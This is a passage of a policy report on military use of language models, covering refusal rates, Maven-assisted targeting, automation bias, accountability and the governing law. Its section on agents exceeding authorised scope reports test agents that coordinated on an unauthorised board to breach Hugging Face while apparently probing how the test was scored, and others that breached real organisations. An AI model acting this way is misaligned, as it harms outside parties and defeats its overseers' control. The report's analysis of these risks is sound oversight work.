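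Armed forces could run the same kind of experiment on their own systems, with the prompts, documents and tools their staff use. They could ask each question many times, with different wording, with and without a deadline, and tell commanders how much the answers varied. The published studies show what to look for, but nobody should copy their percentages into a risk assessment.

### What the military gains and loses by removing refusals

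Refusal is another behaviour that differs between civilian and military use. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. Outright refusal rates ranged from about 26% to 98.2%. The veterans deliberately chose questions that a model might consider unsafe, so refusals must be far rarer across all military work. The researchers also work for a company that builds military models and has an interest in showing that civilian ones fall short. Still, the best argument for the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" is that soldiers need to understand explosives and terrorist tactics to survive them, and a model that refuses to discuss either is of little use to them.

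The same tendency makes a model decline some unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help violating the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a headquarters sends a model 10,000 requests a month, of which 20 are unlawful. The model refuses 5% of the legitimate requests, or 499, and 95% of the unlawful ones, or 19. If the developer removes the refusals, the model helps with 499 more legitimate tasks and 19 more unlawful ones, or about 26 legitimate tasks for each unlawful one. Removing the refusals may be a good decision if the legitimate tasks are warnings about incoming missiles, but it is a terrible one if they are summaries that a clerk could write in an hour.

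The example probably overstates how much protection refusals give. The 322 test prompts were openly unlawful, but a real order to attack a protected building may reach the model as a set of coordinates. A determined officer can also reword the request or give the job to someone else. Touchent found that several models declined to say whether to launch a nuclear strike but answered when the decision was presented as a move in a game. Even so, a refusal can make a hesitant officer stop and call a lawyer.

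A model's refusal rate is also a poor measure of whether it complies with the law of war. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and scored their answers for legal compliance. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1% of the prompts and scored 92%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 10.3% and scored 85%. Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a device in the field, scored 31%. Models that were better at identifying the legal constraints in a scenario also complied better.

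That last finding suggests a better aim than a low refusal rate. A developer could train a military model to answer legitimate questions fully and, when a request appears to break the law, to explain the problem and decline. In doubtful cases, the model could answer with a logged warning. Officers would get more help, and investigators could later see who had ignored a warning.

### Agents that exceeded their authorised scope

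Besides giving wrong or dangerous answers, an AI agent may do something nobody asked for. Developers saw several such cases in their own tests in 2026.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*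 (2026).

In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These cases do not show how often an agent in a supply office would misbehave. Several happened in cybersecurity tests, where the agents' task was to attack something. But military cyber units would give agents the same kind of task, on networks where a mistake could damage an ally's systems or look like an act of war.

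A classified network's isolation from the internet would help keep an agent away from outside targets, but it would not stop the agent from reaching other systems on the same network, which may hold targeting data or control logistics. The safest protection is to give each agent access only to what its task needs, and to enforce that limit with separate software that the agent cannot change. An instruction in the prompt is much weaker because the agent might not follow it.

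Somebody must also notice when an agent oversteps its limits. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had trained the model and was running the test, so an armed force using another organization's model might take longer. The developer could not help if it had no access to the logs.

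OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not yet released the model. If a developer finds a serious problem after delivering a model to a classified network, it can only warn the operator, so testing before delivery matters more for military customers than for civilian ones.

### Would people do better?

The critics' evidence is mostly about models alone, but an armed force has to choose between models and people, who also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed that a hostile aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing. People under stress can see what they expect to see, and a model does not get tired or frightened or want revenge. If a model made half as many mistakes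 as an exhausted analyst, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

The evidence on whether models do better than people is thin. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models' responses could be more aggressive, as Jensen and colleagues note. In another comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both the models and the human participants chose more severe actions as the crisis went on. The case for AI is strongest when people have gone 20 hours without sleep, but neither study compared error rates under those conditions.

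A fair comparison would give the same target assessments to people working alone, a model working alone, and people working with the model. Some people should be rested and others at the end of a long shift. The cases should include decoys and come from past operations where investigators later established what was there. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) provides a partial template. It gave US Military Academy cadets and members of the public a target identification task, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst.

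The comparison would need about 2,300 assessments in each group to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 1% error rate with reasonable confidence. Researchers should also weight errors by their consequences, because bombing a full bus is worse than missing an empty truck. Finding enough cases would be hard, since after many strikes nobody checks who was in the building.

Researchers would also need to count errors per day, not only errors per target. If tired analysts assess 300 targets a day and get 2% wrong, they make six mistakes. A model that assesses 1,000 a day and gets 1% wrong has half the error rate but makes ten mistakes.

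## Do commanders and operators keep control of decisions that a model shapes?

Ten mistaken assessments a day need not lead to ten wrong strikes, because people can intervene between a model's output and the use of a weapon. How many mistakes they catch depends on the points at which they can intervene, the information they can see and the time they have.

### One target in Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is the software that US commands use to find targets and plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, and Palantir is its main integrator. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says that number doubles every six months. At that rate, the system would have had about 80,000 users a year later.

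Suppose a drone films a long lorry under a tarpaulin. A computer-vision model draws a box around it and labels it a possible missile launcher. An analyst can check the label against the video and correct it if it is wrong. A launcher that the model missed is harder to catch, because no box draws the analyst's attention to it.

If the analyst accepts the label, they turn the box into a "detection" with a few clicks and send it on for further work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this step to an audience as "left click, right click, left click" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Staff then add what else they know about the lorry. In 2024, US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources, including satellites, radar and intercepted signals.

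A language model is most useful here, where it can answer an analyst's questions in plain English, summarise reports about the warehouse and look for patterns in thousands of earlier detections. The analyst can check a summary only by reading the original reports, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

Next, the software proposes aircraft or missiles that could hit the lorry and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer can choose another option, ask for more surveillance or drop the target. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* lists developing a target and matching it with a weapon as separate stages of planning air operations. Stanley said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. That was slow, but it meant that more people probably saw each target.

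Finally, someone with authority approves the strike, and a user can order it in the same system. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, according to Defense One (2026). A commander can call off the attack until the aircraft releases its weapon, and sometimes afterwards if the weapon can receive new instructions in flight. A person can therefore stop the process at every step, but everyone except the first analyst, who has the video, works mostly from what earlier steps have put on the screen.

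### Venezuela

Most of the evidence that US forces used Claude in their January 2026 capture of Nicolás Maduro comes from unnamed people. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in February that the military had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters relayed the claim in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

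Anthropic said on the record only that it could not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in a specific operation, according to Fox News' *US troops blasted through steel doors*. The closest thing to an official document is Under Secretary Emil Michael's risk assessment, in which he complains that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, apparently this one.

An unnamed senior official made a similar complaint in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised it with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who denied that the company had voiced any concern, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

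The two sides were arguing about what Anthropic had said, and neither described what Claude had done. Claude was probably used somewhere in the operation, but there is no evidence about how much it influenced anyone's decisions. It might have translated intercepted messages, summarised reports or contributed nothing important.

### Iran

More is documented about the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that his forces used a "variety" of AI tools to sift through data and that people always made the final decision to strike. He did not name the tools, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Central Command counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

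Unnamed defence sources told Bloomberg that Claude had become critical to American operations, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises reports in the Washington Post and the Guardian that Maven, with Claude built into it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven reportedly also recommended weapons, taking stocks and past performance into account, and evaluated the legal grounds for a strike.

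Unpublished Palantir papers that CSIS reviewed list language-model tools for asking questions about uploaded documents and building AI assistants. The papers show what Maven can offer its users, but not which tools Central Command relied on for any particular strike.

The newspapers attributed the coordinates and rankings to Maven as a whole. Computer vision, ordinary database software or Claude could have produced any of them. Kane and Chaudhry's statement that Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets therefore goes further than this evidence. The attackers hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, and Claude may have played a large part in choosing some and none in choosing others.

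That same day, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Iranian state media said that 165 people died, many of them children, while The Intercept reports that 120 schoolchildren died. Defense One reports that a preliminary Pentagon investigation traced the strike to old data. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, but a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change.

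Defense One argues that the strike shows Maven moving targets along faster than people can validate them. That is plausible, but the reported error was in the intelligence data, and people made such errors before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The reported findings do not establish whether Maven or Claude had any part in choosing the school. A faster system can still make such errors more dangerous, because more old entries can reach a commander before anyone rechecks them.

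### Gaza

Israel's best-known targeting systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, are military software rather than commercial language models. Gospel mainly recommends buildings to target, and Lavender helps identify suspected fighters. Israel's defence ministry also used Microsoft's AI services, but it is still unclear how.

The most serious claims about Lavender come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke to the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call in April 2024. They said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, and the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* repeats the 10% figure without giving a source, which makes the figure look better established than it is. The Israeli military said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and analysts had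 to examine each target independently.

*What is Human in Judgment?* cites later Washington Post reporting and says early accounts of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. It attributes how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders accepted before a strike. That would still be serious, because if commanders accept a 70% likelihood that a man is a fighter where they once required 90%, many more people become targets even though the software is the same.

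### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestions more than their accuracy justifies. People may act on a wrong suggestion, or overlook a danger because the machine gave no alert. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. An automated aid had erred, and the crews' established practice was to default to the automatic settings. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice from a machine, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did.

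*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. A supposed teammate then offered an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether it was right.

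People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving advice from the AI, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Some familiarity with AI seems to make people more likely to defer to it, until greater familiarity makes them more careful.

Changing an answer was sometimes reasonable, since the advice was often correct. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen. The study is better evidence about who defers to AI than about how often deferring does harm.

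*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

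Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, they estimated that the cadets accepted it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. If officers behaved like the cadets, they would accept about one in 12 of the AI's mistakes on a task they could check themselves.

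The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, which probably exaggerates their distrust. This figure is described as covering only trials where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four out of nine rounds, which gives roughly 524 trials with advice, and the study counts 516. It therefore seems to have included nearly every trial with AI advice, including many where the cadet was already right, the AI agreed, and there was no answer to change.

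The cadets' results are encouraging, but they do not show how people would act in a wartime headquarters. They were students doing a short online exercise for a little course credit, with no lives at stake. The experiment also could not measure what people miss when a machine gives no alert.

A more accurate model may even make its users less careful, because people who have seen a long run of good suggestions have little reason to check the next one closely. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which the West Point study cites, found that people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

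### From 12 minutes to 72 seconds

People in the experiments had a few seconds for one aircraft at a time, while a headquarters has to divide its time among many targets. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop Maven in a series of exercises. The corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. The ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

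Suppose 20 people do nothing but check recommendations. Together they have 1,200 working minutes an hour, so they can spend 12 minutes on each recommendation if the software makes 100 an hour, but only 72 seconds if it makes 1,000.

Suppose also that 2% of the recommendations are wrong, and that staff catch 90% of the wrong ones with a 12-minute check but only 50% with a 72-second check. These rates are invented to show how the two effects combine.

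| | 100 recommendations an hour | 1,000 recommendations an hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Time to check each** | 12 minutes | 72 seconds |
| **Wrong recommendations** | 2 | 20 |
| **Wrong ones that staff catch** | 1.8 | 10 |
| **Wrong ones that get through** | 0.2 | 10 |

Recommendations increase tenfold, but the mistakes that get through increase fiftyfold. To keep the 12-minute check, the commander would need 200 people or would have to ignore nine out of ten recommendations. Shortening the check is the only response that happens without anyone deciding on it.

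Not every tactical decision is a strike, and the war in Iran did not reach this pace. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, so the same 20 people would have nearly 29 minutes for each. Central Command surely had a larger staff, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war. Making 1,000 decisions an hour a goal is dangerous if no one asks how many of them people can check.

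### Approval and effective control

A strike has formal approval if someone with the authority to order it agrees to it. That person has effective control only if they could have recognised a bad target and stopped the attack, which requires time, information, skill and the freedom to say no.

Giving reviewers more time does little good if they have no independent information. Suppose an analyst, a weapons planner, a lawyer and a commander all review a building that an old database lists as a barracks. If all four rely on that entry, an extra hour would not help them, but a recent photograph of children in the yard would help a great deal. It is not publicly known whether anyone consulted such a photograph before the strike on the school in Minab.

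A skilled operator knows both the task and the ways the machine fails. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from a well-tested teammate, human or AI, and 4.6% when the teammate was still in testing. Giving more weight to a well-tested teammate is sensible, but it protects them only if what they hear about the testing is true. An officer who wrongly believes that a model has passed thorough tests will trust it too much.

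An officer may also have the time, facts and skill to judge a recommendation but feel unable to reject it. In a headquarters with a long queue of targets, a captain who sends back one recommendation in ten slows everyone down. Hegseth's order to tie funding for AI systems to how much staff use them could add to the pressure if commanders take it to mean that they should trust the tools.

David Leslie, an ethics professor at Queen Mary University of London, describes a subtler risk he calls "cognitive off-loading". People who approve a strike may feel detached from its consequences because a machine did the thinking, he told the Guardian, according to The Decoder.

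These problems can be hard to see in the records. A commander who approves all 1,000 of a model's recommendations may have an excellent model or may have stopped checking. To tell which, an investigator would need to know how long people looked at the recommendations, what they opened and how many of the targets later proved wrong.

A commander can also control every strike and still lose sight of what the strikes are meant to achieve. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, argues that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. A system that ranks targets does not assess whether hitting another thousand would end the war.

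### The military's reply

Cooper says that people make the decisions, and Maven does let users correct labels, compare options and reject a target. He also says AI helps leaders "cut through the noise" and act before an enemy can react. CSIS argues that the software can speed up decisions without making the analysis worse.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, has given the best reason to believe this. He recalled that before such software, analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, which is about 14 minutes of analysis in an eight-hour shift. If Maven let an analyst spend half the shift on analysis, they would have 240 minutes, nearly 17 times as much. The headquarters could then handle ten times as many targets and still spend more time analysing each one than before.

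Cukor's percentages are recalled rather than measured, but they show a weakness in the example of the 20 checkers, which assumes that software adds targets without saving anyone time. Whether a headquarters gains or loses control depends on how its commander uses the time saved. If the commander uses all of it for more strikes, and then asks for still more, the staff have no extra time to check targets.

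Some uses of AI for speed don't require this trade-off. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time it takes for threat warnings to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. A crew risks more from a late warning, which could kill them, than from a false one, which might send them off course.

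Software can also add checks that tired people forget. It could show every school and hospital near a target, block a building from being forwarded if it has no recent image, or require a second analyst to identify the object without seeing the first analyst's answer. Requiring a recent image might have revealed the fence in Minab, which had stood for about a decade.

A check is much weaker if it uses the same data as the recommendation. The legal evaluation that the Guardian attributes to Maven could be right that an army may attack a barracks, but it would miss the error if the building was no longer a barracks. To catch that error, the software or a person has to consult a different source.

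There is little public evidence that AI has made American strikes safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined early use of military AI in Somalia. It found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm, which rose after the technology was introduced. AI may not have caused the rise, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began. But anyone who claims that the software protects civilians should be able to show fewer civilian deaths per strike.

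### Who is responsible for a wrong strike?

Suppose Maven recommends a warehouse as a target, an aircraft bombs it, and the building turns out to have been a clinic. The developer of the language model says it never saw the request. The integrator says its software displayed the data the government supplied. The analyst says he followed the procedure, and the commander says he relied on trained staff. All of them may be telling the truth, and still nobody would be accountable to the families of the dead for the mistake.

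Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if a weapon chose its own targets, it might be unfair to blame either its programmer or the officer who sent it out. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. With a decision-support system, a person approves the strike, so in principle someone is responsible. In practice, the blame may fall on the wrong person, such as an analyst who had 72 seconds per target. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

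The companies' distance from the battlefield makes causes harder to trace. An investigator would need the model's answers, the data that Maven combined and a record of what each person saw. The operator and its contractors hold that material, so the organisation under investigation would control most of the evidence.

Military law has long addressed the problem of many hands through command responsibility. A commander can be guilty of subordinates' war crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Commanders therefore cannot escape blame simply by leaving the details to others.

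The same principle suggests who is responsible when staff rely too much on a model. If a headquarters orders its analysts to accept recommendations that do not deserve such trust, *What is Human in Judgment?* attributes the result to the senior officers who wrote the procedure, not to bias in the analysts. A commander who demanded 1,000 decisions an hour, even though the staff said they could properly check only 100, could not credibly blame the software for the results.

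Command responsibility addresses only part of the problem, because it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. An analyst who honestly mistakes a clinic for a warehouse usually hasn't, even if the mistake kills dozens of people, and nobody can put software on trial as a subordinate. The commander may also have had no warning of such mistakes, especially if nobody counted the model's errors.

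When a mistaken strike is not a crime, an armed force can still remove a commander for negligence, compensate the victims' families and change how it approves targets. But the pressure to act quickly may have come from much more senior officials who never saw the target. Developers and integrators are outside the chain of command, so any duty to prevent such a strike or help explain it must come from their contracts or other law.

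## Which laws and international rules cover military AI, and where do they stop?

The law of armed conflict applies to an armed force whatever software it uses. Civilian AI laws apply mainly to the companies that develop and sell models, and they largely don't cover military use. Much of what commercial models do for armed forces, including recommending targets, is not fully covered by either.

### The law of armed conflict

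The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, comes mostly from the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocol I of 1977. The United States and Israel never ratified the protocol, but both accept many of its rules on attacks as binding custom. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that these rules already apply to autonomous weapons, even though no treaty specifically covers such weapons.

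Suppose military planners are considering an attack on a fuel depot next to a market. The principle of distinction requires them to aim only at military targets, so they need good reason to think the depot supplies enemy forces. Proportionality forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to check the target and reduce the harm to civilians.

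A model can help with precaution. If it estimates that 200 civilians would be near the fuel depot at noon but only three at 3 a.m., planners who can wait should strike at night. It is much harder for a model to judge whether three deaths would be excessive. The law doesn't set how many civilian deaths are acceptable for destroying a given amount of fuel, and the military advantage depends on the situation. It is large if enemy tanks will refuel there before an attack at dawn, and close to nothing if they left yesterday.

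The law also sets no percentage for how sure an attacker must be. Protocol I requires attackers, when in doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a building such as a school is not in military use. A commander who accepts a lower confidence score before a strike is therefore making a legal decision, even if the choice looks like a software setting.

The law of armed conflict forbids attacking a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, so a lawful target can become unlawful within seconds. A legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, fears that autonomous weapons will misread signs of surrender or injury, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). A drone that recognises soldiers by their uniforms and rifles might miss that one has just dropped his rifle and raised his hands.

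Protocol I places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. Courts judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander may therefore rely on a model within reason, but that reliance would be hard to defend if nobody had tested the model for the task or staff had already reported its mistakes.

### When does a model count as a weapon?

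Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use. The article does not bind the United States, but Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974. States review their own weapons and seldom publish the results, and many have no known review procedure.

The article does not define a weapon. A model that shortens memos is not one, while drone software that chooses which lorry to hit is part of a weapon and needs review. A model that ranks targets for an officer is harder to classify. It hurts nobody by itself, and maps and radios also influence attacks without being weapons. But the article also covers methods of warfare, and a headquarters that takes 1,000 targets from a machine's list has arguably adopted a new method, even if its bombs are old. This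 seems the better reading, because reviews are meant to find unlawful effects before anyone suffers them, but states have not agreed on it.

On that reading, lawyers would have to review a model together with its task. The same copy of Claude might need no review in a payroll office but a thorough one in a targeting cell. An integrator could create the need for a review by connecting an unchanged model to targeting data.

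Updating a model raises a similar problem. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews says a state should review a weapon again after modifying it. Suppose two versions of a model each identify 95% of test targets correctly, but the old version mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in 0.1% of cases and the new one does so in 2%. A lawyer reviewing the update would need to know about that increase, which the overall score doesn't show.

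Fully reviewing every version would be hard within Hegseth's 30-day deadline for deploying new models. Reviewers could instead approve a system for use under stated conditions and specify in advance which test results would require a new review.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government said that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. It also said that human judgment does not require manual control, so a commander could exercise that judgment before launch.

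Other parts of the directive are more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls. The armed forces must test it in realistic conditions, and again after software changes. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

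The directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. Defense One describes a stricter rule when it says Pentagon policy requires people to select every target. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need, and some weapons do not need them, such as supervised systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles. The directive also excludes cyber tools, so it would not apply to an AI agent that attacked a power grid.

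The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can attack without further input, even if an operator can override it. A drone that attacks unless an operator objects within a minute would therefore need senior approval, but officials could still give it.

Decision-support systems such as Maven fall outside the directive because they are not weapon systems. Suppose a model lists 50 lorries, an officer picks one, and a guided missile strikes it. The missile counts as a semi-autonomous weapon, so its design and testing must meet the directive's requirements. The model does not have to meet them, although a mistake in its list could kill the same people as a fault in the missile. The officer must still follow the law of armed conflict.

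The January 2023 edition appears to have still been in force in late November 2026. OpenAI's February contract with the Pentagon cites it, and there is no public sign of a replacement. Congress requires the defense secretary to notify its defense committees within 30 days of a change. But officials could grant more waivers, which would weaken the policy without changing its text.

### Where civilian AI law stops

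The European Union's AI Act is among the broadest civilian AI laws, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armed forces. The act's preamble justifies it on the grounds that member states remain responsible for their own national security and that international law is better suited to military AI.

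The exclusion depends heavily on the word "exclusively". If a company sells the same system to hospitals and armies, it must meet the act's requirements for that system, but an army that uses it only for defence does not have to. If the army later lends the system to the police to watch a demonstration, the act applies to the police's use of it.

The exclusion in Article 2(3) refers to AI systems, but the act puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. They must document their models and, for the most capable ones, assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A developer that sells a model in Europe still has these duties if armies buy the model too. The duties would not apply to Claude Gov as long as Anthropic supplies it only to US national security customers. It is less clear whether they would apply to a model that a European developer made only for armies, because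 the exclusion does not mention models.

The United States has no comparable federal law, but some states regulate developers of the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

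California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so the risk of a model contributing to a lawful American airstrike that killed 60 people would not count. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulates developers. Neither state could dictate how the Pentagon uses a model, because the US Constitution does not let states regulate federal operations.

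In November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, adopted a Russian draft resolution on AI governance that left out military use. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes a form of self-regulation, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The reported terms concern how companies supervise themselves and set no limits on military use. An outside auditor could ask a developer how it decides which armed forces to supply, but the developer cannot tell the auditor what happens to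 its model on a classified network if it cannot see that itself.

### Legal duties after a transfer

Suppose a developer sells a model to civilians in Europe and California and delivers another copy to a classified American network. The developer must document the civilian model and report serious incidents involving it to an outside authority, but its duties for the military copy come mainly from its contract. The armed force must obey the law of armed conflict when it uses the model, as it would with any other tool. It does not take over the developer's reporting duty, and the developer may never hear of a serious incident involving the military copy.

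Victims of a mistaken strike would also struggle to sue the developer in an American court. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter whose escape hatch the pilot could not open, the Supreme Court recognised a defence for military contractors. The defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about.

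A developer that adapted a model to the Pentagon's specifications might be able to use this defence. It would be harder for one that delivered its ordinary commercial model, since the Pentagon would not have specified the design. Even without the defence, courts are often reluctant to hear claims about combat. The requirement to warn at least gives developers a reason to disclose faults they know about.

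### Does the world need a treaty on autonomous weapons?

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The convention has 128 parties, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

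States do not agree on whether autonomous weapons already exist. WGCU reports expert warnings that they are months away, while The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries already use weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The two accounts may differ partly because they define autonomous weapons differently. Navies have had guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically since about 1980, but a drone that searches a city for individual people raises very different legal questions.

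On 4 September 2026, an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on elements for a possible set of rules, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised them at a meeting recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirm that existing law applies. They also call for human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk and ways to hold people accountable. Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

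**States that want a treaty.** Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, 66 of them parties to the convention. Only about 40 had said they were ready at the start of the group's March session, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

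The best argument for a treaty is that present law relies on judging each attack, but the user of an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or where and when. A ban on unpredictable weapons would settle whether they may be used before anyone launched one. Austria added that without common rules, each country would interpret the law for itself. One country could require an operator to approve every target while another gave the operator two seconds to object, and both could claim to keep humans in control.

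A treaty would also be harder to set aside than a Pentagon directive. Developers in countries that joined would have less reason to fear losing a contract to a domestic rival with looser rules. This reassurance would be weaker if their customers could buy from a country that had not joined.

Russia is among the states that think existing law is enough. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

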